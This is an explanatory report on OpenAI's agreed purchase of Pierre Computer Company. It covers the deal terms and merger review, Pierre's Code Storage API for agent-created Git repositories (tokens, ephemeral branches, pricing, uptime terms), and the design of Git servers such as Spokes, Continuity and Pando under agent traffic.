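# OpenAI's agreement to buy Pierre Computer Company for Codex

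## The agreement and the company being bought

OpenAI's agreement to buy Pierre Computer Company, a small maker of tools for software developers, became public on 4 November 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a statement about a page long. Almost everything known about the terms comes from that statement. Some of it describes the situation that day, some consists of promises about what will happen after the sale, and a good deal of it states ambitions. Press reports did not always distinguish between these.

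### What OpenAI announced

The only existing link between the two companies' products is in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by editing files, running commands and checking the results. OpenAI said that anyone who has browsed files or reviewed a change in the app has "already used Pierre's Trees and Diffs libraries". Trees lists a project's files, and Diffs shows what has changed in them. Both libraries are open source, so OpenAI could build them into its app without buying Pierre, under the same licence as anybody else, and it would keep the versions it already has if the deal fell through.

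Git is the standard open-source system for recording the history of a set of files and combining changes that people make in parallel. Code Storage is Pierre's paid service that lets an application create and manage Git repositories (a project's files together with their recorded history) through an API. 吕 (2026) mistakenly reported in *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI had described Code Storage as already integrated into Codex. OpenAI said the integration would come after closing, when ownership passes.

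According to the statement, Pierre's open-source projects will remain open source, and OpenAI will contribute to them. Customers can "continue" using Code Storage after the deal closes, while OpenAI works on bringing the service's features into Codex. OpenAI gave no dates for these promises and did not specify how long customers can keep using the service.

OpenAI wants to work with Pierre's team to "set the standard for modern software development", from an agent's first branch (a named line of work in a repository) until the finished code goes live. It wants Codex to be the place where developers and agents take on their most ambitious projects, and it hopes to open up the future of source control, the job that Git does, for the whole industry. It also wants Codex to connect the code a company ships with the decisions of the people who work there. This last goal is the most specific, but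 even for that one OpenAI named no product, and it is hard to see how anyone could check in two years whether OpenAI had achieved it.

OpenAI did not disclose the price, the form of payment or the expected closing date. It also did not say whether Code Storage will remain a separate product once its features are built into Codex. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*, also reported that the terms were undisclosed.

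The Brazilian outlet Jornal 24 Horas reports in *OpenAI encaminha compra da Pierre Computer, startup rival do GitHub* (2026) that Code Storage will go into Codex from 2027. The article relays a story that the American news site Axios ran on the day of the announcement, with confirmation from OpenAI, so the date may well have come from OpenAI by way of Axios. But Jornal 24 Horas does not attribute the date to anyone, the same article gets Pierre's founding year wrong, and OpenAI's own statement does not commit the company to anything in 2027. The date is best treated as a plausible plan.

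The headlines also disagreed about whether the purchase had already happened. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acquires Pierre Computer to Supercharge Codex* (2026) opened by saying that OpenAI "has acquired" the company, but the deal had not closed. An agreement to acquire a company commits both sides to a sale once certain conditions are met. The buyer pays and takes ownership at closing. Before then, a regulator can object or a condition can fail, and some announced deals never close. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) was the most exact, saying that OpenAI "has agreed to acquire" Pierre. Deutscher's "plans to acquire" is also safe, though a little weak for a deal that already has closing conditions.

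### Pierre's path to Code Storage

Pierre's founders are Jacob Thornton, the chief executive, and Ian Ownbey, the chief technology officer. *Pierre*, a profile of the company by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, includes their own account of their careers. They met as early engineers at Twitter, where Ownbey had been the first intern and had left college at 19 to lead the platform team. Thornton co-created Bootstrap, a free toolkit for building web pages that became one of the most popular projects on GitHub, and later worked at Medium. In 2016 the two founded a mobile app called Bumpers. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, eventually bought it, and they spent the next five years there leading a product platform team. Their staying on after that sale is presumably of some interest to a buyer that wants the team.

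Pierre began in 2023, according to 吕 and to Wayfinder's *Pierre*, the page of an investor that put money in that year. Jornal 24 Horas gives 2024, but the accelerator Y Combinator lists Pierre in its Winter 2023 batch. By November 2023 Thornton was also giving interviews as Pierre's founder and chief executive, as in *A Convo w/ Jacob Thornton* (2023), from the makers of the Arc web browser.

Pierre's first product was a tool for people reviewing each other's code, not storage for AI agents. The founders pitched it against GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub is a code host, a service that keeps repositories on its servers and adds accounts, review and automated tests. Developers on GitHub use pull requests to propose merging one line of work into another and to discuss the changes before accepting them. In a launch post hosted by Y Combinator, the founders argued that these requests often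 lack context and take too long to approve. They also said that designers and product managers can't easily look at them, and that the discussion gets lost when engineers move to a chat program. Pierre would let the author of a change put explanations beside the code, rearrange the changes into a sensible reading order and break a large request into smaller pieces. Reviewers, including those who weren't engineers, could talk in real time next to the code. The founders were looking for a handful of fast-growing teams of about 25 to 50 engineers to try it.

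The plan had widened by the time of the Arc interview, when Thornton was "building a new git platform" meant to take engineers from an idea to a live preview in one package. An undated question-and-answer page, apparently written by Pierre about 18 months after work began, describes the company as a modern, engineering-focused peer to Linear, Notion and Figma, in a market that GitHub and GitLab then occupied. Pierre meant to charge per seat, with an extra fee for CI (continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change), and later to offer versions that large companies could run on their own servers. It planned to compete with GitHub for human developers, which was hard for a company of about ten people.

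On 14 October 2025 Pierre announced Code Storage, a product whose main users are programs rather than people, so per-seat pricing would not make sense for it. Pierre Computer Company's *INTRODUCING CODE.STORAGE* (2025) described it as "white-label" Git infrastructure, meaning that other companies build it into their own products under their own names. Pierre expected AI to produce more code in the next few years than people had written in the history of computing, and all of it would need to be stored. Pierre argued that Git suits the job because it gives every saved state a fixed identity that an agent can return to, and because branches let people and agents work side by side. But very few teams have managed to run Git at large scale.

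Pierre also listed what it kept hearing from companies that had tried to manage without such a service:

- Some had assembled their own systems on general-purpose cloud file storage, and found them slow and brittle.
- Others were rebuilding pieces of Git inside ordinary databases and struggling to keep the copies consistent.
- Synchronising with GitHub was complicated and took up a lot of time.
- There was an "overwhelming fear of Microsoft shutting off API access", especially after Microsoft moved GitHub into its AI organisation.

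This is a sales document, so its list is not a survey of the market. The last item reads oddly now because Pierre was advertising independence from a large company with its own AI business, and a year later it agreed to be bought by another such company.

The change of direction was probably less abrupt than it looks. In the same announcement, Pierre wrote that it had spent "the last few years building and operating" the distributed Git system underneath Code Storage. A company trying to replace GitHub needs such a system, so Pierre probably took the storage layer of its earlier platform and began selling it as a separate product. Pierre Computer Company's *Git infrastructure at scale* lists Lovable, Bolt, Poke, Anything, Amp and Parahelp among the customers. Lovable and Bolt generate whole applications from a user's description, so they have to create a repository automatically for each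 new project.

OpenAI also wrote that it had long admired the care Pierre brings to reviewing code. It mentioned an edit mode in Diffs, for correcting a line on the spot, and Highlights, a library that colours code as a developer types it or an agent streams it. OpenAI is therefore buying the results of both phases of the company, the review tools and the storage.

Pierre is small. Y Combinator lists a team of ten and Wayfinder lists "2-10", while Jornal 24 Horas, following Axios, reports about 15 developers. These figures need not conflict, since the highest is the most recent and start-ups seldom update their profiles. Y Combinator gives Pierre's location as San Francisco and Wayfinder gives it as New York. The launch post explains the difference, as Thornton lived in San Francisco and Ownbey in New York.

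Pierre names few of its other staff but lists their former employers, including Cloudflare, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Stripe. In October 2025 it claimed "over 150 years of expertise" across the team. That would average about ten years each for fifteen people, so they are mostly senior engineers, and hiring them may be worth as much to OpenAI as the software. 吕 reports that Pierre had raised about $24 million in total, without a breakdown by round or investor. The amount raised does not indicate how much OpenAI is paying.

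### Merger review and the wait for closing

In a legal note at the end of its statement, OpenAI said that closing depends on customary conditions, including regulatory approvals, and that it and Pierre remain "separate and independent companies" until the deal closes.

The main US law behind such a note is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires the parties to a large enough deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait before closing. The FTC adjusts the size threshold every year, and the basic figure for 2026 is $133.9 million. The wait is normally 30 days. If the agency reviewing the deal wants more information, it can issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after both parties have complied. This can take many months. The parties can close if the agencies take no action before the waiting period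 ends. The agencies do not formally approve deals, and the government can still sue afterwards.

A deal worth more than $133.9 million but no more than $535.5 million needs a filing only if the companies are also large enough. A target that manufactures nothing generally must have at least $26.8 million in total assets. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't matter. OpenAI is easily large enough, but Pierre might not be. It has raised about $24 million and has been paying engineers since 2023, so it could well have less than $26.8 million in assets.

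The legal note about approval does not establish that the price, which the companies withheld, was at least $133.9 million, nor does it set an upper limit. The sentence is standard, and OpenAI attached a nearly identical one in June 2026 when it announced its purchase of Ona, a company that runs secure cloud environments for agents. The wording also covers regulators outside the United States, whose thresholds do not always depend on price. At most, the note is weak evidence that the lawyers expected to file somewhere.

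The promise to stay separate until closing is also a legal duty. If a deal needs a US antitrust filing, the buyer may not take control of the target before the waiting period ends. Doing so is called gun-jumping. The Sherman Act, the general US law against anti-competitive agreements, also treats the two as independent firms until closing, whatever the size of the deal, so they could be breaking the law if they agreed on prices or divided up customers before then. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty, then a record for gun-jumping, after the buyers took over ordinary business decisions at the target too early.

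This means OpenAI and Pierre can plan the integration now but cannot carry it out yet. OpenAI should not set Code Storage's prices or decide which customers Pierre takes on, and Pierre should be careful about showing OpenAI its customer contracts, some of which are with companies that sell their own coding tools. OpenAI can keep using Trees and Diffs because their open-source licences allow it.

On 5 November, *OpenAI moves deeper into software infrastructure with Pierre acquisition plan* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the deal was still subject to regulatory approvals and other conditions. Neither company had announced a closing by early December. This is not a sign of trouble, because if the companies had to file in the United States and did so on the day they announced the deal, the 30-day waiting period would have ended only on 4 December. Parties often take a couple of weeks after signing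 to file.

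## Code Storage: Git repositories created by software

Code Storage has an API, a set of calls that one program can make to another. A customer's application can use it to create a repository on Pierre's Git servers, write and read files there, and delete the repository, without a person opening a web page. Code Storage has no accounts for the application's users and no pages where they could review or discuss code. The customer's own staff get a dashboard, mainly for managing keys.

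Thornton called this "headless" Git infrastructure on the discussion site Hacker News in February 2026, and compared it with Stripe, which runs the payment service behind other companies' checkout pages. Somebody who asks Lovable for a website never signs up with Pierre, although Pierre's servers store the website's code. One commenter described the product as "git init --bare" as a service, referring to the command that makes an empty repository on a server. That is about right for one repository, but it is harder to host millions of them, some of which several agents may be changing at once.

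### Creating a repository and granting access to it

A customer starts by creating a pair of cryptographic keys in the dashboard. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can only check them. According to the Code Storage authentication guide, the customer keeps the private key and Pierre stores only the public one.

The customer's server creates a repository with one call, and Pierre lists the options in Code Storage's *createRepo()*. The customer can choose a name, such as `team/project-alpha`, or let the system generate a random one. The repository can start empty, as a copy of another repository, or with a link to one on GitHub. Pierre supplies libraries for TypeScript, Python and Go, and programs in other languages can send the same requests over HTTP.

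Before an agent can use the repository, the customer's server has to write it a token, a short piece of signed text in the standard JSON Web Token format. The sample token in Code Storage's *Core Concepts* contains:

- the customer's organisation name
- a label for the program that will use the token, so that it can appear in logs
- the name of a single repository
- the permitted operations, in this case reading and writing
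- the times of issue and expiry, which are one hour apart

The server signs this text with the private key and gives it to the agent. When the agent makes a request, Code Storage checks the signature with the public key, and refuses the request if the token has expired or doesn't cover that repository or operation. The customer doesn't have to ask Pierre for tokens, so a platform can issue thousands a minute without waiting. An agent that tries its token on a different repository gets the same "not found" reply as for one that doesn't exist, so it can't use the token to discover the customer's other repositories.

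Permission to write includes permission to read according to Pierre's *Core Concepts*, but not according to the company's newer authentication guide. Requesting both permissions avoids the problem.

Customers are responsible for keeping tokens short-lived. Most of Pierre's examples use tokens that last an hour, but an ordinary key sets no upper limit, and the full example in Code Storage's *Installation & Setup* creates a token that lasts a year. Customers can enforce a limit by registering a restricted key, whose tokens last at most an hour. The one-year example is a poor one to copy, because deleting a key to cancel one leaked token also cancels every other token the key has signed.

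### Reading and writing, with or without Git

An agent that has Git installed can use Code Storage like any other Git server. Pierre explains in Code Storage's *Git operations* that the token goes into the repository's web address in place of a password. Anyone who copies the address therefore has the same access until the token expires. The agent clones the repository (copies it to its own machine), changes files, records a commit and pushes it back to the server. A commit records the state of the whole repository and links to the state before it. Each commit has a 40-character identifier that Git computes from its contents.

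Agents usually do this inside a sandbox, an isolated machine that a platform rents temporarily and then discards. In its sandbox guide for Code Storage, Pierre recommends cloning only the newest commit of one branch, because an agent fixing a bug rarely needs the project's whole history. The guide covers three competing sandbox providers, Modal, E2B and Daytona. If one has an outage, the platform can start a sandbox at another and clone the same repository there.

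An application can make a commit without first cloning the repository, which would be wasteful when only a few files need to change. Pierre Computer Company's *Changelog* has an entry for this call dated 21 November 2025. The application sends a request that specifies the branch, the author, the message and the files to add, replace or delete. Code Storage carries over all other files, builds the commit on the server and returns its identifier. The application can also send a diff (a listing of the lines that changed) instead of whole files, which suits language models because they often produce changes in that form. Other calls read a single file, search the text of a repository or download all its files as a compressed archive.

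On Hacker News, Thornton gave the example of a change to ten files. Saving it through GitHub's REST API takes about 15 requests, ten of them to upload the files, while Code Storage needs one. The count is fair for that API, but a program that already has a local copy of the repository can send all ten files to GitHub in a single push.

### Temporary branches, forks and saved work

A branch in Git is a ref, a name that points to a commit, and a new one takes up almost no space. But agents create many branches that nobody will look at again, and these would soon make it hard to find the ones developers care about. Pierre addresses this with ephemeral branches, which *Ephemeral Branches* (Solomon, 2025) describes as disposable and designed for work driven by language models.

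Ephemeral branches have their own space on the server. An ordinary clone leaves them out, and Code Storage never copies them to GitHub. They share stored files with the ordinary branches, so they need little extra storage. When somebody wants to keep the work, one call promotes an ephemeral branch to an ordinary one. In Pierre's examples, the customer deletes ephemeral branches, although the name suggests that they expire by themselves.

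A fork provides more thorough separation because it is a new repository that starts from a chosen commit of an existing one and has no connection to it afterwards. In Code Storage's *Forking Repositories*, Pierre suggests forks for project templates and for giving each agent its own workspace.

The choice between forks and branches matters most for read access. A token covers a whole repository, and the branch rules a customer can add to the token restrict only writing. Agents on separate branches of one repository can therefore generally read each other's work. If they shouldn't, perhaps because they work for different clients, the platform should give each its own fork. A fork still contains the original's branches and history up to the point of copying, so it keeps only later work private.

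Pierre describes Code Storage's branch rules in *Branch Protection*. The rules are stored in the token rather than the repository's settings, so two agents can have different limits in the same repository. Each rule applies a restriction to branches whose names match a pattern. The restriction can block all writes, block only writes that would replace existing history, or require every commit in a push to be signed with a registered key. Code Storage applies the first rule that matches, so a customer can confine an agent to branches whose names begin with `agents/` by writing a rule that allows those branches, followed by one that blocks all others.

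The rules are flexible but easy to get wrong. A write that matches no rule goes through, so forgetting the second rule leaves the agent unconfined, while putting the rules in the opposite order blocks it completely. A rule for `main` does not cover an ephemeral branch with the same name, because the server stores that branch under a longer name. Since the repository itself has no protection, one carelessly written token can allow `main` to be overwritten, however strict the other tokens are.

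Ephemeral branches can also save work from long tasks, which may outlast the sandbox they started in. Code Storage's *Store Session State* describes giving each agent session one ephemeral branch and adding a commit whenever there is a state worth keeping. The commit can include a small file of notes on the task alongside the code. If another agent needs one of the files, the platform passes that agent a pointer containing the repository's name, the commit's identifier and the file's path. A commit never changes, so everyone who follows the pointer reads the same version. But the commit stays readable only while some branch leads to it, so the platform has to keep the session branch until nobody needs its commits.

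Code Storage moves a repository that nobody has touched for a week from fast disks to cold storage, and brings it back before the next read. The cold storage is object storage, the cheaper bulk storage that cloud companies sell. A platform moving a large archive to Pierre can skip the week's wait by uploading to a special address, which schedules a repository for cold storage as soon as the upload finishes, according to the Code Storage import guide.

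### Three attempts at one task

Suppose an agent platform keeps a shop's website in a repository, and the shop's customers can't log in. The platform has three agents fix the bug separately and keeps the best result. The steps below follow Code Storage's *Run Parallel Attempts*, though Pierre's example uses four attempts. Letters stand for commits, and A is the latest commit on `main` when the work begins.

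| Step | What the platform or its agents do | What changes on Code Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The platform notes the identifier of A | Nothing |
| 2 | It creates three ephemeral branches from A | Three new refs appear, all pointing to A, with no copied files |
| 3 | It starts three sandboxes, each with a token for one branch | Nothing, since the working copies exist only in the sandboxes |
| 4 | The agents save their work | Attempt 1 gains commit B, attempt 2 gains C and then D, and attempt 3 gains E |
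| 5 | The platform compares the diffs from A to B, D and E, and runs tests | Nothing |
| 6 | It promotes attempt 2 to an ordinary branch, `agent/fix-login` | A new ordinary ref points to D |
| 7 | It deletes the branches of attempts 1 and 3 | Nothing leads to B or E any more |

The first step makes the comparison fair because all three agents start from the same files, even if other people add commits to `main` while the agents are working. Any differences between their diffs therefore come from the agents.

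In step 4, each commit adds the new versions of the files that changed, new listings for the folders they are in, and a short record of the author, message and previous commit. It refers to the data already stored for A for everything else. If the website takes up 500 MB and each agent changes two small files, the three attempts add some kilobytes to the server, while three full copies would add 1.5 GB. The sandboxes still have to download the files they work on.

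Code Storage provides the diffs in step 5 and leaves the choice of winner to the platform, which can use tests, a human reviewer or another model. Promotion leaves `main` unchanged and creates an ordinary branch, which somebody can review and merge. If the repository is linked to one on GitHub, this is the first point at which the work could appear there. A platform that wants to study why the other two attempts failed needs to keep their branches instead of deleting them in step 7.

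Suppose the second sandbox fails after the agent has saved commit C and edited two more files. The two edits and any running programs are lost, but the branch still points to C and the other two attempts continue. Following Code Storage's *Resume Sandbox Work*, the platform looks up C in its own records, starts a new sandbox with a new token, restores the files as they were at C and continues on the same branch. An agent that commits every few minutes therefore loses only a few minutes' work. Its conversation with the model survives only if the platform saved that too.

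A sandbox that has only lost its connection is harder to handle, because it may reconnect and try to write. Each write can therefore include the ID of the commit expected at the tip of the branch. If the new sandbox has already moved the branch from C to D, the old one's write still names C, and Code Storage rejects it with the error `precondition_failed`. If the old sandbox writes first, the new one receives the error. Neither can silently overwrite the other's work, but the platform has to decide which should continue. For agents that push with Git, the rule against replacing history also prevents silent overwrites.

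The sandbox might also stop running after it saves a commit but before the platform records the commit's identifier. The platform's records would then be one commit behind, and the replacement sandbox's first write would fail. The platform can recover by listing the branches and reading the actual tip.

### What Poke and Lovable do with it

Pierre published case studies of two customers on 6 August 2026. All the figures in them are Pierre's own.

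Poke is an assistant that people use by text message. Thornton (2026), in *How Poke stores not just code, but agent memories*, reports peaks of 40,000 Git operations and 2,000 new repositories a minute, with 95% of pushes finishing within 90 milliseconds. Much of what Poke stores is not code. It includes the assistant's memory of its users, their automations and shareable "recipes" that set the assistant up for a task. Git's version history is useful for managing memory. In Code Storage's *Agent memory*, Pierre recommends noting the latest commit of the memory repository at the start of a session, so that the agent reads the same version throughout. The history also shows when an error entered the memory, and the platform can undo it.

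*How Lovable stores code at scale with Code.Storage* (Thornton, 2026) reports that Lovable creates over 8 million repositories a week, with a peak of 250 a second. The weekly figure averages about 13 a second, so the peak is about 19 times the average, though it may come from a busier week. Pierre needs enough capacity for the peak, and much of that capacity must sit idle the rest of the time unless other customers need it. Lovable's traffic reached 15,000 operations a second, about 22 times Poke's peak. The case study also mentions "90,000+ operations at peak" but gives no unit of time, so this figure is of little use.

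Thornton also reports a "230% improvement" in Lovable's median fetch latency, the time it takes to retrieve data from the server. A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure presumably refers to speed. If fetches are 230% faster, they run at 3.3 times the old speed and take about 70% less time. If Thornton meant 2.3 times the old speed, they take about 57% less. On the first reading, the 160% improvement in pushes means they take about 62% less time. The case study does not give the times in milliseconds or describe Lovable's previous system, which Pierre says was not built for Lovable's scale. A large improvement would be easier to achieve if that system was slow.

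These are sales documents, so their claims deserve some caution, especially the latency figures. The claimed scale is easier to believe because Lovable could contradict a false count of its own repositories, and one of its engineers, Will Rudenmalm, calls Pierre "foundational infrastructure" for the company in the case study.

### Prices and the uptime commitment

Code Storage was in private beta in February 2026, when Thornton was still letting customers in one by one. By December anyone could sign up. Pierre charges by use and publishes its rates in its *Pricing Simulator for Code Storage*. Hot storage, for repositories used in the past seven days, costs $0.005 per gigabyte per hour, or about $3.65 a month. Cold storage costs $0.0002 per gigabyte per hour, or about 15 cents a month. Customers also pay $0.06 for each gigabyte they send and $0.15 for each one they fetch.

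The simulator's sample bill is for 20 GB of hot storage, 250 GB of cold storage and 250 GB of traffic in each direction. It comes to $162 a month, including $73 for hot storage and $36.50 for cold storage. The Starter plan has a $20 monthly minimum, which counts towards usage.

Several people on Hacker News thought the service was expensive. One estimated $30,000 a year for a terabyte, and another objected to paying for uploads at all. At the current list price, 1,000 GB of hot storage would cost $43,800 a year. Large customers can negotiate discounts, and Ownbey pointed out that repositories go cold once nobody has read them for a week. A gigabyte that is uploaded and never used again costs about $2.60 in its first year, against nearly $44 if it stays hot. The pricing suits a platform whose users abandon most of their projects much better than it would suit a company with a busy codebase.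 A backup or security scan that reads every repository once a week would presumably keep them all at the higher rate.

Pierre Computer Company advertises unlimited requests and storage, repositories of up to 32 TB and "30+" concurrent writes. "Unlimited" seems to mean that there is no fixed quota, since the API documentation for Code Storage describes capacity as "dynamic" and includes an error for clients that have to slow down.

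Pierre promises that the service will be available 99.99% of the time each month, which allows a little over four minutes of downtime in 30 days. But Pierre Computer Company's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) excludes upgrades, emergency repairs and up to two hours a month of scheduled maintenance. Scheduled maintenance alone could therefore make the service unavailable for about 0.3% of the month without breaking the promise.

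The compensation for downtime is small. A customer gets a credit of 4% of the monthly fee if availability falls below 99.99% but stays at or above 97%, a level that allows more than 21 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. A platform that pays $10,000 a month and loses access to its repositories for 20 hours would get a $400 credit. The credit rises to 25% when availability falls below 92%. The customer must claim it within five days of the end of the month and has no other remedy under the agreement.

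The agreement also defines availability as the service being available to help with "the labeling of Customer Data". Code Storage doesn't label data, so Pierre evidently reused another company's contract without changing this line. The mistake probably makes no practical difference, because any court would see what was meant, but a customer who depends on the service should ask for a corrected version. Enterprise customers can negotiate their own terms.

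### What Pierre has said about the architecture

Thornton said on Hacker News that Pierre had spent over 18 months quickly rebuilding GitHub's infrastructure, "with a lot of help from early GitHub folks". He described the result as GitHub's "spoke architecture" with some modern changes and object storage for cold repositories. Pierre's site describes the system in similar terms and adds that it is "quorum-based". In such a system, several servers hold a copy of each repository, and a write succeeds once enough of them have accepted it. If one server fails, another takes over.

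Pierre's descriptions do not give the number of copies or how many servers must accept a write. When Pierre launched the product in October 2025, it claimed that reading and writing were about 60 times faster than in similar systems built on Amazon's or Cloudflare's object storage, but it did not describe a test. A large advantage is plausible because object storage is slow for many small reads and writes, but the exact multiple would depend heavily on which system Pierre chose for the comparison.

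## How Git servers cope with many agents writing at once

OpenAI already had its own new Git server, Pando, when it agreed to buy Pierre. *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) described Pando on 2 November, two days before the deal became public. Pando handles all development in the company's monorepo, a single repository that holds most or all of an organisation's code. GitHub, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor have also described new version-control systems in recent months. They give much the same reason, which is that coding agents produce more traffic than the older designs can comfortably handle.

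### Why the old servers fell behind

OpenAI reports that commits to its monorepo grew more than 14-fold between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. An engineer who once pushed one change and waited for its tests can now have Codex prepare several at a time. Each push also starts several automatic test jobs that fetch the new commit, so reads grow along with writes. From late 2025 the old system could not handle the load. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that fetches and pushes slowed down, merges failed, and reliability at one point fell below 90%.

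The growth extends beyond OpenAI. The weekly round-up *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) relays figures from GitHub's annual conference showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. GitHub has added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage this year. Commits grew two and a half times between August and September, a jump so steep that a few very heavy users or a change in counting may account for part of it.

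People usually work for a while and then synchronise a batch of changes, whereas agents push and fetch at any moment (Iaso, 2026, *Cutting objgit's RAM usage*). The same post reproduces a GitHub chart for August 2026, in which three quarters of repositories had fewer than 100 Git events and the busiest had about a billion, an average of roughly 370 a second. A large code host therefore needs to handle a few extremely busy repositories and a huge number of nearly idle ones, and a design that suits one group can be wasteful or slow for the other.

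### What the copies have to agree on

A Git server stores refs and objects. Objects include commits, file contents and folder listings. Git computes each object's identifier from its contents, so an object with a given identifier is the same on every server that has it. Refs, however, change with every push.

When an agent pushes, it sends a packfile, which is a compressed bundle of Git objects, and a request to move a ref from one commit to another. Nobody can see the new commits until the ref moves, so the servers can copy packfiles among themselves in any order. Ref updates are harder because two agents may both try to move `main` from the same old commit to different new ones, and only one can succeed.

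One machine would avoid the problem, but it can fail, and it cannot serve thousands of test jobs. *Git at any scale*, Martí's article for Cursor, describes several attempts to get around these limits. One was to put every object in a distributed database. Reading a project's history means following links from commit to commit and folder to folder, and the server doesn't know which object it needs next until it has loaded the previous one, so a network trip at each step makes this very slow. Shawn Pearce, an engineer at Google, built such a system, and it worked well enough for ordinary operations but made cloning too slow. GitHub tried sharing its disks over a network, and that failed too.

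*Introducing DGit* (2016) describes the solution GitHub settled on, which keeps complete, ordinary Git repositories on the servers' own disks and copies them between machines. GitHub's reason, which Martí also gives, is that even a simple history command may load thousands of objects one after another. DGit later became known as Spokes.

### Three-phase commit in Spokes

Spokes keeps its copies in agreement by a method called three-phase commit. In Martí's account, a push goes as follows:

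1. A coordinator sends the packfile to every server that has a copy of the repository.
2. It asks each server to prepare the ref update. The server locks the branch, checks that it still points to the commit the agent started from, and votes for or against.
3. If a majority votes in favour, the coordinator announces that the update will go ahead. This extra round lets the servers finish the job if the coordinator then crashes.
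4. The coordinator gives the order to commit, and the servers move the branch and release the lock.

After that, all the copies are up to date, so any of them can answer any request. Martí says this is one of three choices in Spokes that have proved right over the years, and that most Git hosts use some variant of the design. Code Storage apparently does too, since Thornton compared its architecture to GitHub's "spokes".

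However, each round lasts until the slowest server replies. Every added copy increases the chance that one of them is slow, so adding copies to serve more readers makes writing slower. The monitoring company Datadog had this problem with the Git servers behind its own test jobs, where adding a machine increased replication work instead of relieving the load.

In an OpenAI test, 1,000 clients pushed separate commits, and three-phase commit took 56.52 seconds to handle them. That is about 57 milliseconds a push, or 18 pushes a second, roughly what one would expect if the pushes had to go through one at a time with several network trips each. OpenAI chose the conditions, and the test imitates the traffic it built Pando to handle. The result illustrates the method's weakness but doesn't measure how fast GitHub's own servers are.

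Spokes is also wasteful for small repositories. An agent may create one, write to it twice and never use it again, but Spokes still keeps three copies on fast disks. These copies are the authoritative record, so the operator has to track where each one is and keep checking it for damage. If two of the three are corrupted, the repository can no longer accept pushes. Martí works for a GitHub competitor, but these faults follow from the design, and GitHub's own plans address most of them.

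### A write-ahead log in Continuity

For each repository, Cursor's system, Continuity, keeps a write-ahead log in Amazon's S3 object storage service. It saves changes to this log before applying them. Continuity treats the log as the authoritative record and the repositories on its servers as temporary copies.

When a server receives a push, it writes the packfile to its own disk and uploads it to S3 at the same time. It then prepares the ref update on its local copy and adds the push to the log's index, a small file that lists the entries in order. It updates the index with a compare-and-swap, in which S3 replaces the file only if nobody has changed it since the server last read it. If another server has changed it, the attempt fails and the server tries again with the new index. The agent gets its confirmation only after all these steps succeed.

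Before answering a fetch, a server checks S3 for changes to the index, which takes less than 10 milliseconds on average. If the index has changed, the server catches up before replying, so readers always see the latest state. The servers don't have to vote, and a busy monorepo can have hundreds of copies while a small repository has one. An idle repository needs none, because any server can rebuild it from the log.

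But every push to a repository must go through the same index, even when the pushes are to unrelated branches. Continuity combines several pushes into one update where it can. Martí reports up to 120 pushes a second with standard S3 and more than 300 with a faster version. At 120 a second, 1,000 pushes would take a little over eight seconds. That is much better than OpenAI's result for three-phase commit, although the two companies tested under different conditions.

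GitHub independently found a similar limit. Nesbitt reports that one of GitHub's prototypes, which also kept a log with a single index file, handled at most a few hundred writes a second. GitHub then divided the refs among several files, which raised the write limit, but every read had to check all the files.

### What Pando gives up

If one agent pushes to a branch called `fix-login` while another pushes to `new-menu`, Continuity has to put the two pushes in order, but Pando doesn't. Pando saves each push as a packfile in blob storage (also called object storage) and records each branch's new position in a separate database. Simultaneous pushes conflict only if they update the same branch, in which case one has to fail under any design.

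In exchange, the repository no longer has a single agreed state at every moment. Suppose a push to `fix-login` finishes at noon and a push to `new-menu` finishes one second later. A client that reads both branches shortly afterwards may get the updated `new-menu` with the old `fix-login`, a combination that never existed. A backup program that copies the whole repository could save that combination.

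OpenAI calls the remaining guarantee causal consistency. A system is causally consistent if no reader sees a change before the changes it depends on. Readers may still see unrelated changes in different orders. A Git commit depends on the commits before it, so a client that sees a new commit on a branch must also be able to get its history.

Most work on a monorepo doesn't need more than this. A test job checks out one commit, and a reviewer usually looks at one branch. Merging into `main` moves a single ref, so Pando still catches two merges that conflict. The risk is to programs that compare the positions of many branches, such as backups, mirrors and some release tools.

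Martí takes a stricter view and puts the consistency of Git data above everything else. He gives the example of a hundred test machines, three of which cannot find the commit they are supposed to test. He is criticizing eventual consistency, which is weaker than causal consistency and only requires copies to agree sooner or later. But the same failure could conceivably happen under causal consistency if the message that starts a test reaches a machine before the branch update does. Pando has carried production traffic since April 2026, so OpenAI has presumably either prevented this or found it rare enough to tolerate.

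### Sending the same packfiles again

Independent branches speed up writes, but most of a monorepo's traffic is reads. In an ordinary fetch, the client lists the commits it wants and the commits it already has. The server follows the links from the wanted commits, leaves out whatever the client has, and makes a new packfile from the rest. With thousands of test machines, it does this thousands of times. Datadog considered putting a cache in front of its servers but realized this wouldn't help, because the servers would still have to do the most demanding computation separately for each client.

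Pando avoids most of this computation by sending clients the packfiles that other clients have pushed. Those packfiles would normally be hard to reuse. Before a push, the server advertises its branches, and the agent's copy of Git leaves out every object the server already has. If the agent's work builds on somebody else's unfinished branch, a client without that branch can't use the packfile.

OpenAI's solution is for Pando to advertise only the trunk, the main line of development, when an agent pushes a new branch. The agent then sends a packfile of everything in the branch that isn't in the trunk, so anyone with the trunk can use it. Some packfiles repeat objects that Pando already has from another branch, but this adds little data because the median packfile made this way is under 20 KiB, according to Nesbitt.

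When a client fetches, Pando replies with an empty packfile and a list of links to stored packfiles. The client downloads the stored packfiles from a cache in its region, which has the right file more than 99% of the time. The links use Git's existing packfile-uri feature, but OpenAI had to fix problems with it and has contributed the fixes to the Git project. OpenAI's public version of Git includes further improvements, such as downloading and indexing several packfiles at once. Ordinary Git clients still work with Pando, though OpenAI's version is presumably faster.

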